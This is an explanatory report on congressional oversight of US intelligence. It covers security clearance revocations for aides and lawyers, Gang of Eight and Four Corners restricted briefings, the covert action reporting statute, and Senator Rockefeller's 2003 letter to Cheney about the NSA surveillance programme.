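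Mark Zaid's case is closer to that of a congressional aide, because the President named him personally. Zaid represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Gabbard announced in March 2025 that she had revoked his clearance, and later that month Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 others. Zaid sued in May. In December Judge Amir Ali ruled that the government could not apply Trump's order to Zaid (Cappelletti, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*, 2025). Ali described the case as "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025).

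Zaid had regained his access by January 2026, but Ali's ruling gives him limited protection. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government said it would obey the ruling while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke his clearance again for new reasons. An agency that loses a case like this one may document its reasons better the next time it revokes a clearance.

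The government also appealed the law firm rulings. In March 2026 it told the court it would drop those appeals, but it changed its mind a day later. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could review such a revocation. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he took the same view of a revocation based on race or religion, or on someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

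Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, said the White House had skipped the careful 13-step analysis the executive normally uses. Abbe Lowell made a similar argument for Zaid. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* quotes him as saying that his client had received "no notice" and "no investigation", among other missing steps. Lowell also stressed that in earlier cases an agency began the process and weighed the facts, but here the President decided first and told the agencies to carry out his decision.

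This is a reasonable way around *Egan*. The Court deferred to the executive because predicting who will leak takes expertise. If nobody made a prediction, a court has no expert judgement to defer to. It is uncertain whether the D.C. Circuit will accept the argument. Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent let the court resolve the clearance dispute. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, one lawyer who followed the hearing said the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of winning something back.

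The D.C. Circuit had apparently still not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Clement was discussing a possible Supreme Court appeal if the court divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

So far, some district judges have blocked revocations that the President openly used as punishment. Their rulings have not established a general right to challenge the loss of a clearance, and Reilly lost on allegations that were just as political. No ruling on a congressional aide appears in the coverage of these cases or of Gabbard's list.

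An aide in Bitar's position could use much of Zaid's argument, since Gabbard made no specific accusation against him. But Gabbard signed the memorandum on the 37 herself, so Lowell's point about a President who decides first might not apply. The aide could also argue that the executive had interfered with Congress, which neither Zaid nor the law firms could do. That might persuade a judge that more was at stake than one person's career, or it might make the judge wary of a quarrel between the other two branches. A lawsuit may yet test these arguments. In August 2026 Zaid told Military Times that he was preparing a suit for several people who had lost clearances since January 2025, but he did not say whether any of them worked for Congress (*Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026).

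### The effect on aides who keep their clearances

The executive needs some power to revoke clearances. If an aide passed secrets to a foreign government, an agency could not reasonably be expected to keep showing the aide its files until a committee chair agreed to stop. But the executive could use the same power against an aide who had only asked unwelcome questions, and under the broad reading of *Egan*, no court could determine whether it had done so.

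An aide who knows this may behave differently even if nobody makes a threat. Many people who advise Congress on intelligence have worked for the agencies or hope to work there later, as Bitar's career illustrates, and they need a clearance for those jobs too. An aide deciding whether to press an agency about a failed programme has to consider that doing so could damage their whole career. The member might also have to wait until after the inquiry had ended for a replacement to be cleared, and a cautious member might avoid hiring anyone the administration dislikes.

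The power also affects the people who bring information to Congress. In February 2020 Shelby Pierson, then the intelligence community's election threats executive, told lawmakers that Russia had "developed a preference" for Trump in the coming election. Trump dismissed the assessment, and in 2025 she was on Gabbard's list. Gabbard did not say why, so nobody can show that Pierson lost her clearance because of the briefing, but officials preparing to brief Congress could easily conclude that she did. Whistleblowers with classified complaints depend on cleared lawyers such as Zaid, and fewer of those lawyers may be willing to take a case that angers the White House.

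There is little evidence that any of this has weakened oversight. Hannah believes the purge was meant to frighten serving officers into silence, but he is one of its targets and is describing a motive rather than an effect. The House Democrats called the chilling effect on the intelligence workforce "impossible to overstate" but offered no measure of it, and they made no such claim about their own staff. Nobody appears to have studied whether cleared aides have asked fewer questions or left their jobs since August 2025. Such a study would be difficult because an aide who decides not to ask a question leaves no record of it.

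Democratic members' continued public criticism of Gabbard is weak evidence that the revocations intimidated nobody in Congress, because members need no clearance and so had none to lose. Their aides do need clearances, and Schiff's office declined to comment when Bitar lost his.

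## How do briefings for members only work, and why are notes and staff excluded?

Members of Congress hold no security clearances for the executive to revoke, but it can still limit what they learn by briefing only a few of them. For covert actions, a statute lets the President tell eight congressional leaders instead of the two intelligence committees. For other sensitive intelligence work, the agencies have by custom often told only four. Members who attended such briefings have complained that they could not take notes, bring staff or talk to colleagues about what they heard. The statute does not contain those bans, and the committees' rules do not appear to either. The members say the executive insisted on them.

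### What the statute requires

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its role. An example would be the CIA funding an opposition movement abroad, at the President's direction, while hiding that the money is American. Ordinary spying is not covert action, because the definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

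The President must first make a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will play a significant part, and it cannot authorise anything illegal. In an emergency the President may decide first, as long as someone records the decision at the time and a written finding follows within 48 hours.

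Normally the President must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. The agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must give them the material they request for their work. Agencies must do this only as far as "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" allows. In practice an agency makes that judgement first, because it holds the information.

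The President can withhold a finding from the full intelligence committees by determining that limiting access to it is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The finding can then go to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The President may add other congressional leaders. Congress wrote this exception, but the President decides when to use it, and the statute gives neither the committees nor the eight leaders a way to overrule that decision.

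A President who restricts access has further duties, most of which Congress added or tightened in 2010. The President must provide a written statement of reasons, give each committee's chair a signed copy of the finding, and record which members received it and when. The President must also tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms. This description can be very general, since it need only be "consistent with the reasons" for keeping them out.

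Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to every member of both committees or submit a new statement that limited access is still essential. Each new statement starts another 180-day period, so the President can renew the restriction indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes the new statement as going to all committee members, but under the current text it goes only to the leaders who may receive the restricted notice. The President never has to give the excluded members the full reasons, so the only people in Congress who can judge those reasons are those already told of the finding.

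A President may also tell nobody in advance, but the statute then requires the President to "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service points out that, oddly, a President who tells no one beforehand must tell both full committees afterwards, while one who tells eight leaders can keep everyone else uninformed for much longer.

The meaning of "timely" notice has never been settled. Congressional negotiators wrote in 1991 that it meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that deadline but would rely on his constitutional authority if he withheld notice for longer.

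### The origin of the Gang of Eight

In 1980 President Carter ordered a covert attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and decided not to tell the intelligence committees in advance. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence who had refused to clear members' personal aides, briefed the committees only afterwards. A senator who was angry that no members had been told beforehand came up with the idea of telling a smaller group.

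Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was reportedly furious. He said anyone who leaked such a plan "would be hung up by his thumbs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. Others sympathised with Carter. A senior Republican on the committee said "To hell with the Congress" because every extra person told put lives at risk. Bayh suggested that future presidents could tell a special group of five or seven, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", and later that year Congress set the number at eight.

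Bayh therefore offered the small briefing as an alternative to no briefing at all. The law's sponsors also expected the restriction to be temporary. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the full committees would learn of an operation at a time "the eight leaders determine is appropriate", under procedures that the committees would write. Congress did not give the leaders that power in the statute. Since 2010, the statute has left it to the President to decide every 180 days whether to keep the information restricted.

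Congress stated a narrower purpose in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Negotiators from both chambers wrote that the President should use the procedure only for a covert action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about it. They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge of the action among its own officials just as tightly.

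This test is sensible because if hundreds of officials and contractors know about an operation, it is hard to argue that telling a few dozen committee members would endanger it. But the negotiators put the test in an explanatory statement and left the words "risk to life" out of the statute, so a President does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

### Four Corners briefings

The Gang of Eight provision does not cover intelligence collection, such as tapping a foreign official's telephone. The law also requires agencies to keep both intelligence committees fully informed of collection, with the same qualification about sources and methods. But agencies have often briefed only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, a group known as the Four Corners or the Gang of Four.

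These briefings rest on custom. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the statute nor the rules of either committee provide for them. The practice predates the committees, which Congress created in the mid-1970s, and their leaders have generally accepted it.

| | Gang of Eight | Four Corners |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Covert action | Mostly sensitive intelligence collection |
| Members told | Four party leaders and the two senior members of each intelligence committee | The two senior members of each intelligence committee |
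| Basis | Statute, since 1980 | Custom |
| Who restricts the briefing | The President | The intelligence agencies, with the committee leaders' acceptance |
| Written reasons | Required | No statutory requirement |
| Review after 180 days | Required | No statutory requirement |

Under an intelligence community directive, each agency also determines which of its activities it has to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). An agency can therefore decide first whether a new collection technique is significant enough to report, and then whether to tell four members or everyone on both committees.

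Intelligence chiefs have defended some use of the practice. At his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper told senators that the law gave him latitude over how to inform the committees of a very sensitive matter, but not over whether to inform them. Leon Panetta, nominated to run the CIA in 2009, said it could be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. He promised to discuss with those leaders when to inform the full committees, which would give Congress some say, though the promise bound only him.

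The two kinds of briefing have also become harder to tell apart. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive also gives Gang of Eight notices for especially sensitive activities other than covert action, a practice the statute does not address. The group has even been notified of open warfare. Before American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the eight members and reached seven, according to Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. The White House presented these calls as notice to Congress.

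Congress could ban Four Corners briefings or write rules for them. But the committee leaders, who are best placed to demand this, already receive the information. Turner's exception for the party leaders' aides had a similar effect.

### Where the bans on notes, staff and discussion come from

In January 2006 Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Bush about the National Security Agency's surveillance. She complained that members in restricted briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers "or even discuss the issues raised with their committee colleagues". Senator Jay Rockefeller had raised similar problems in a 2003 letter. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the House committee, reportedly said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings during the Bush administration. He said the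 administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots".

The Congressional Research Service found that the committees' detailed rules do not appear to include general procedures for Gang of Eight notices, although the sponsors of the 1980 law had expected the committees to write them. According to members who took part, any procedures seemed to have arisen "at the executive branch's insistence". The evidence for this is thin because the service cites only Harman's letter, but Reyes's account agrees with hers.

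The service also found that no statute clearly bars committee leaders from telling their own committees what they heard, and that no statute governs whether cleared committee staff can see the information. Bayh said that he and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, kept a couple of restricted matters to themselves but "decided to tell" the entire committee about a couple of others. Leaders of the House committee have sometimes shared restricted information with their party leaders.

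In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee proposed letting the committees decide who would hear about covert actions, and the White House threatened a veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* suggested that the change might be unnecessary, given what the Congressional Research Service had found. It may be legally unnecessary, but a leader who shared a secret against an agency's wishes would have to worry that the agency would tell her less next time.

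The executive restricts briefings to reduce the risk of accidental or deliberate disclosure. It excludes notes and staff for the same reason, since notes are a copy that the agency does not control and every aide is another person who might disclose the information. This seems a good enough reason for an overnight rescue, but a much weaker one for a programme that lasts for years. The intelligence committees have secure rooms where notes could be kept, and their senior aides already hold clearances for compartmented information. The agencies have sometimes admitted the committees' staff directors to Four Corners briefings, so even they do not always regard staff as an unacceptable risk.

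The bans also help an agency by making its briefings harder for members to question, an advantage that has little to do with leaks. A member without notes has trouble comparing this year's briefing with last year's. If an official says that government lawyers have approved a programme, a member without a lawyer may not know what to ask next. The official, meanwhile, can consult the agency's files and lawyers.

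Some of these limits come from the House itself rather than the executive. A House rule lets the Intelligence Committee bar members from outside the committee from taking notes or bringing aides when they read its files.

An agency can also set terms for members who visit its premises. Two Republican representatives, Anna Paulina Luna and Eric Burlison, went to CIA headquarters in May 2026 to ask about disputed historical files. They had to give up their phones and could not bring aides or notepads, according to The Blaze's *Inside the Langley showdown over JFK and MK-Ultra secrets* (2026). The column is partisan and weak evidence on its own, but the conditions it reports resemble those Harman described.

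### What a briefed member can do

Restricted briefings reduce the number of people who can object to a covert action and the help those people can get. They do not deprive anyone of a veto, because neither individual members nor the full committees have one. In 1980 Senator Howard Baker secured a provision that Congress had no power to approve the start of any particular covert action.

A briefed member can still argue with the President or take the matter to congressional leaders. Peter Hoekstra, who led the Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, said he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He thought it was "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing, though he had been complaining to a President of his own party.

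Congress can also use its control of money. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which Congress refills every year. It can spend what is already in the reserve without Congress's approval, but the eight leaders could press the committees not to refill it. If Congress denies funds for an intelligence activity, the U.S. Code forbids the agencies to spend money on it.

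This power is hard to use in secret because the leaders would need votes from colleagues who did not know what the money was for. They could tell those colleagues about the operation, as the sponsors of the 1980 law had intended, or ask them to cut the budget on trust. A member who respected the ban on discussion could only do the second.

Supporters of restricted briefings can fairly say that the alternative is sometimes to brief no members at all. Even Rockefeller, who had good reason to dislike the procedure, wanted to keep it. In 2009 he and the Republican senator Olympia Snowe wrote that it could "serve an important purpose for quick and timely notifications" about extraordinarily sensitive covert actions. They supported it for fast notice, which does not require excluding the rest of the committee for years.

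Critics say that presidents have overused the procedure and that members have received too little information for meaningful oversight. Outsiders cannot easily check the first claim. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether presidents had limited the procedure to highly sensitive covert actions, whether they had given the required reasons, or whether the eight leaders had ever decided to inform their committees. The second claim has better support, because several members who attended the briefings have described the restrictions in similar terms.

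Restricted briefings can also be politically useful to a President. In 1980 Congress wrote that consulting its leaders would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". If a programme later causes a scandal, the administration can say that senior members of both parties knew about it. A member who had doubts may find it difficult to show that she did more than listen, because she had no notes and no lawyer or anyone else to talk to.

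### The surveillance and interrogation programmes

The Bush administration used restricted briefings for two long-running programmes, the National Security Agency's surveillance and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Cumming, 2010), an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, describes a dispute over whether either programme was a covert action.

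Dennis Blair, President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, told senators at his confirmation that the surveillance and interrogation programmes both "involved sensitive collection activities rather than covert actions". The law therefore did not expressly allow Gang of Eight notice for either. Panetta agreed about the surveillance but did not address the interrogations. Michael Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, said the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action".

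Blair and Panetta seem right about the surveillance. Its purpose was to acquire intelligence, and the statute excludes activities with that purpose from its definition of covert action. The CIA programme is harder to classify, because the agency questioned prisoners to obtain intelligence but also ran secret prisons abroad.

According to Cumming, the administration initially told only the Gang of Four about each programme. Those first briefings did not fit the Gang of Eight provision, whether the interrogation programme was a covert action or intelligence collection. If it was a covert action, as Hayden said, the statute called for notice to at least the eight leaders. If it was intelligence collection, as Blair said, the agencies had to inform both full committees unless the qualification about sources and methods excused them.

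The administration's best legal argument would rest on that qualification. When Congress enacted it in 1980, the accompanying report accepted that agencies might "in extremely rare circumstances" withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection programme. An agency could reasonably rely on this to withhold the name of a source or the location of a listening device. It is hard to justify treating the existence of a whole programme as one of its sensitive aspects.

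Most members of the intelligence committees had no chance to make this argument at the time. *Turf Wars*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, says that neither committee was informed about the CIA programme and that the White House briefed just four congressional leaders. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study, whose summary it released in 2014, found that for years, until 6 September 2006, the CIA had restricted information about the programme to the committee's chairman and vice chairman. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who was on the committee in 2006, said in a March 2014 speech that Hayden had briefed the other members on 6 September, only hours before President Bush disclosed the programme to the public.

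Blair told the senators that the limited notices had "prevented" the committees from carrying out their oversight responsibilities. This was easy for him to say because he needed their votes and was criticising a previous administration. Once in office, he said he would recommend a veto of a bill containing the Senate committee's stricter rules on covert action notices. Congress passed a version of those rules anyway, and President Obama signed it in 2010.

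The 2010 rules would have only partly helped. A President who treated the interrogation programme as a covert action would now have to tell every committee member that a restricted notice existed, and reconsider the restriction every 180 days. If an agency called the same programme intelligence collection, neither requirement would apply. The executive chooses the label, so it has a large say in which members hear about a programme and how long the others are excluded.

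### Restricted and withheld information in 2025 and 2026

After American forces struck Iran in June 2025, the press obtained an early assessment suggesting that the strikes had failed to destroy critical parts of Iran's nuclear programme. The administration responded by limiting the classified information it shared with Congress. A senior White House official told CNN that the administration believed the assessment leaked soon after it was posted to CAPNET, a secure system for sharing documents with lawmakers, according to Shafaq News' *Trump to limit Congress access after Iran strike report leak*. The timing may have justified an investigation, but it did not show that anyone in Congress was responsible, because executive branch officials also had the assessment.

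Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, later cited two people familiar with the matter who said that lawmakers and their staff had twice briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Tulsi Gabbard's office. The first interruption came in the days after the June 2025 attack, and the second came after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Both interruptions came when members most needed to know whether a military operation had worked.

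A dispute over a whistleblower complaint is better documented. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, with the intelligence community's inspector general. The Gang of Eight did not see it until February 2026. PBS reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters the law required such a complaint to reach Congress within 21 days. Republicans rejected the complaint as an attempt to smear Gabbard.

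Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint. Newsday reports that the office blamed the delay on the 2025 government shutdown and a long legal review of the complaint's many classified details. Warner said the Gang of Eight had negotiated for six months to get access.

On 24 February, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Gabbard about two remaining problems. Their letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites the inspector general's explanation that missing security guidance was one cause of the delay. Gabbard had told the inspector general that her acting general counsel never informed her she still had to provide the guidance. The complaint therefore needed guidance from Gabbard, its subject, to move forward.

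The complainant still lacked that guidance when Warner and Himes wrote. They said the law requires the director to explain how a complainant can contact the intelligence committees securely, even if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible. Earlier that month, the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, had told CNN (2026) that he was waiting for instructions on sharing the complaint with the full committees. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, accepted in a letter to Gabbard's lawyers that very sensitive intelligence made the task challenging, but said it was "not an impossible" one and should not have taken nearly eight months.

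The eight leaders also could not check what they had read. Their copy of the complaint was heavily redacted, and when members of the group asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused "due to the assertion of executive privilege". This privilege usually protects the deliberations and communications of the President and senior advisers. Warner and Himes said using it to withhold this type of intelligence report was unprecedented, and asked whether the President had asserted it himself. According to press accounts, the report concerned a conversation about Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm even that, although both belonged to the small group that the executive trusts with information about its most sensitive covert actions.

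## What did Senator Rockefeller's 2003 letter record, and what did it change?

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on the President's Surveillance Program and then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he could not judge what he had heard, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult either. The letter stayed secret until December 2005. It later proved that he had raised concerns at the time, but no available source shows that it changed the programme.

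### The briefing and the letter

Rockefeller dated the letter 17 July 2003, the day of the briefing, at which the Director of Central Intelligence, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cheney met him and the other three senior members of the intelligence committees. emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007), a post on a blog critical of the programme, names those three as Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, and Representatives Porter Goss and Jane Harman.

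The July 2003 briefing was probably Rockefeller's second on the surveillance. A timeline by the NSA Office of the Inspector General lists a briefing on 29 January 2003 for the heads of both committees, including the Senate vice chairman, a post Rockefeller had taken up that month. emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008) gives the same date. But when Rockefeller released the letter, his staff said he had first learned of the surveillance on the day he wrote it, according to UPI. The timeline does not show how much briefers told him in January, but he may have had six months to think about the programme before he wrote.

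The Washington Times (2005) reported that Rockefeller wrote the two-page letter by hand because the information was too highly classified to share with staff or type on his office computer. He told Cheney that he was keeping a copy as a record, in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. Roberts, who had no wish to help Rockefeller, later confirmed that the copy had been in the committee's vault. Congress therefore had custody of the copy, even though the executive had set the conditions of the briefing.

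### What Rockefeller argued

Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that the security restrictions kept him from consulting staff or counsel about the programme on his own, which left him "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He added that he could not settle his concerns without more information and some "independent" legal or technical expertise. He did not say that the programme was illegal or ask Cheney to stop it.

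The officials who briefed him had lawyers and engineers, so he could have put questions to them. But their answers would have come from the people whose work he was supposed to check. Harman recalled officials assuring her in January 2003 that the programme complied with the law and that senior Justice Department officials reviewed it every 45 to 60 days. (Some of the department's own lawyers later found serious flaws in the early legal work.)

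Harman's later experience is the best evidence that the lack of counsel mattered. In an account that emptywheel quotes, she said she became free to consult outside experts when President Bush acknowledged the surveillance on Saturday 17 December 2005. That day she telephoned a former CIA general counsel and, after nearly three years of briefings, got her "first inkling" that the programme did not comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that generally requires a court order for this kind of surveillance inside the United States.

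Her account warrants some caution because it also excuses her failure to object earlier. In March 2004 she had attended a briefing at which, according to other members, officials discussed the Justice Department's objections. Those objections might have prompted her to ask about the law even without a lawyer's help.

### The comparison with Total Information Awareness

Rockefeller told Cheney that the briefing reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project under John Poindexter that aimed to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal records. Congress was already trying to stop the project. In February 2003 Bush had signed a law that would end its funding after 90 days and required a report to Congress. When the 90 days ran out, the Pentagon renamed the project Terrorist Information Awareness. According to emptywheel, the Senate voted unanimously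 on 18 July, the day after Rockefeller's briefing, to block its funding.

Rockefeller could vote against the Pentagon's project in public, but under the terms of the briefing he could not tell other senators that the NSA was doing something that worried him for similar reasons.

The comparison looks better now than it could have to the public in 2005. The *NSA IG Report*, a working draft by the NSA's inspector general, describes two telephone companies sending the agency hourly or daily files of records covering every call on their long-distance and international networks. Both companies had begun before the July briefing. It is unclear whether Cheney's briefing covered these records or Rockefeller inferred something like them. In either case, Rockefeller, who had no technical training, had noticed a resemblance that an engineer could have helped him test.

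### After the letter

Cheney probably never replied. The evidence is a line in James Risen's book *State of War*, quoted by the digital rights group EFF: there is "no evidence" that Rockefeller "ever received a response". An unpublished reply could still exist. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney again in March 2005, this time about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. A National Archives finding aid (2022) lists emails in which Cheney's staff discussed receiving that letter, but it does not mention an answer.

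In his 2003 letter, Rockefeller did not ask for a cleared lawyer, pose a specific question or set a deadline, so Cheney could leave it unanswered without openly refusing him anything.

The wording of the President's authorisations is a better test of whether the letter changed the programme. The NSA Office of the Inspector General compared the paragraph defining the permitted surveillance in each authorisation and found the same version in use from 9 January 2002 to 14 January 2004. So for six months after the letter, Bush kept renewing the programme on terms he had set a year and a half before it. The paragraph changed in March 2004, during a dispute with the Justice Department's lawyers. Officials might have changed their practice without changing the paragraph, but no source describes this.

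On 10 March 2004, while the Justice Department was refusing to support the programme's renewal, the White House briefed all eight congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel, later testified that those present had reached a "consensus" to continue for the time being. Rockefeller called his account "untruthful", according to *Memo refutes Gonzales' surveillance testimony*, a 2007 news report reposted by NBC News Clone. Tom Daschle, then the Senate Democratic leader, also disputed it. Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, accepted that most of those present had supported continuing but said she had dissented. Goss's spokeswoman said he did not recall anyone saying the programme must end.

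The next day Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, had to decide whether to continue without the Attorney General's signature. He told the inspector general that he did so because the members he had briefed the day before were supportive, he knew the programme's value, and NSA lawyers considered it legal. No law gave the eight leaders a veto, but Hayden treated their apparent agreement as a reason to continue. A clear objection from several of them at the briefing might therefore have had more effect than Rockefeller's letter to Cheney, which Cheney had apparently not answered.

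### The release and Roberts's rebuttal

After the *New York Times* revealed the surveillance on 16 December 2005, administration officials defended it partly by saying they had briefed Congress. Rockefeller released his letter on 19 December. *Democrats scramble to say they didn't tacitly approve Bush's NSA surveillance* (McCullagh, 2005) linked to a copy on the Federation of American Scientists website. In a statement quoted by Progress Pond, Rockefeller said the administration had never given the members it briefed "an opportunity to either approve or disapprove" the programme.

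Roberts answered the next day. He said a senator had significant tools for influencing the executive and that "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller* prints his full statement, in which he said Rockefeller could have talked to him or other briefed members, objected to Cheney during a briefing, or pursued legislation.

Rockefeller could have talked to Roberts. Members said the restrictions kept them from consulting colleagues outside the briefings, but no source shows that those who attended were barred from talking to each other. Roberts said Rockefeller never asked him or the committee to act. Rockefeller might not have persuaded him, since Roberts later called the programme "legal, necessary and reasonable", according to Fox News' *Sen. Roberts*. But Rockefeller does not appear to have sought his support in asking for a cleared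 committee lawyer, a request that would have been harder to refuse from two senators than from one.

The two men contradict each other on the second point. Roberts said he had no recollection of Rockefeller objecting and remembered him expressing support to Cheney many times, most recently two weeks earlier. But Rockefeller opened his 2003 letter by saying he was writing to "reiterate" his concern, which implies that he had already raised it. The letter was his own account, but he wrote it that day to a man who had been in the room and would have known if it was false. The letter was also an objection to Cheney, so Roberts was wrong to say that Rockefeller had told nobody. Roberts could still be right about later briefings. In the reply that The Washington Times (2005) quoted, Rockefeller did not address the claim of repeated support and said the real question was whether the administration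 had fully informed Congress.

Legislation was the least realistic option, because Rockefeller would have needed votes from senators who did not know the programme existed. Gonzales described the same difficulty for the administration in December 2005, when he said officials had discussed amending FISA with certain members of Congress. Those members advised that the administration probably could not get the change, and certainly not "without jeopardizing the existence of the program". It is hard to see how Rockefeller could have safely brought a bill to Congress if the administration could not.

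The Senate's control of defence spending offered Rockefeller a narrower route. The NSA Office of the Inspector General records a December 2001 briefing for the two senior members of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, whom emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) names as Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens. If Rockefeller knew they had been briefed, he could have raised his concerns with them without revealing the programme to anyone new, but it is unclear whether he knew.

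Rockefeller did use the committee's powers once the programme was public. In February 2006 he proposed an investigation, but Roberts postponed a vote until 7 March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Roberts called an investigation "currently unwarranted" in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senator Roberts Issues Statement on Terrorist Surveillance* (2006). This obstacle came from inside Congress, and Roberts had just told Rockefeller that senators had plenty of ways to act.

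### Forty-nine briefings and no request to stop

The Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI reported that, by the NSA's count, it gave members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings on the programme between 25 October 2001 and 17 January 2007. Seventeen took place before the press disclosure, which leaves about 32 in the 13 months after it, nearly twice as many as in the preceding four years.

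An earlier official list has slightly different numbers. *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006), a USA Today article, says the government had counted 30 briefings by May 2006, half of them since the disclosure, and that 31 members had attended at least one. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* adds that those members made 95 visits in total.

Hayden told the inspectors general that no one at the many briefings had ever suggested that the NSA should stop the programme. Senior members of both parties had been briefed and could have asked questions, and he took their silence as acceptance. This was not an unreasonable conclusion for an agency head, since members of Congress rarely hesitate to tell an agency when they think it is doing something wrong.

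Rockefeller answered that members had never had a real chance to approve or disapprove. If he could not evaluate the programme, his failure to demand its end did not show that he endorsed it. A member who had doubts but no lawyer to consult also faced a hard choice, because demanding that the programme stop might have ended a lawful one that was preventing attacks.

Rockefeller's letter does not contradict Hayden's statement, because Rockefeller withheld his endorsement but did not ask for a halt. Pelosi's account is harder to reconcile with Hayden's statement. She said she had supported the Justice Department's objections at the March 2004 meeting, which comes close to suggesting that at least part of the programme should stop. No public transcript establishes what she said there.

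The number of briefings does little to resolve this, because it does not measure what officials explained. Daschle said his briefings had "omitted key details". The same argument returned in 2013, after new disclosures about NSA surveillance. The White House listed 22 briefings on the law behind its email monitoring and 13 on the law behind its collection of phone records. Rockefeller asked, "What does 'brief' mean?", according to WVTF's *What Did Congress Really Know About NSA Tracking* (2013).

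Members' silence is weak evidence of approval, since the administration had denied them the help they needed to object with confidence. But that denial does little to excuse their silence, because they did not need legal training to ask at every briefing for permission to bring a lawyer.

### Pelosi's letters

Pelosi had written to the NSA on 11 October 2001, when she was the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. According to the USA Today article, she asked for briefings on surveillance after the September attacks and raised concerns about the President's authority to conduct wiretapping. The first briefing on the programme followed two weeks later. The timing suggests her letter may have helped bring it about, though the White House might have briefed the committees' leaders anyway.

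In December 2005 she said she had also expressed "strong concerns" in a letter to the administration after learning what the NSA had permission to do. The Washington Times reported that she could not release the letter because it was classified. She may have meant a second letter, since the one in October predated the first briefing.

Rockefeller could publish his letter and use it to defend himself, while the public had only Pelosi's account of what hers said. He had named no programme and described no technique, which probably made his letter easier to release but left readers in 2005 unable to tell exactly what had troubled him. A more specific objection is a more useful record, but the member who writes it is more likely to need the executive's permission to show it to anyone.

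### How more members gained access

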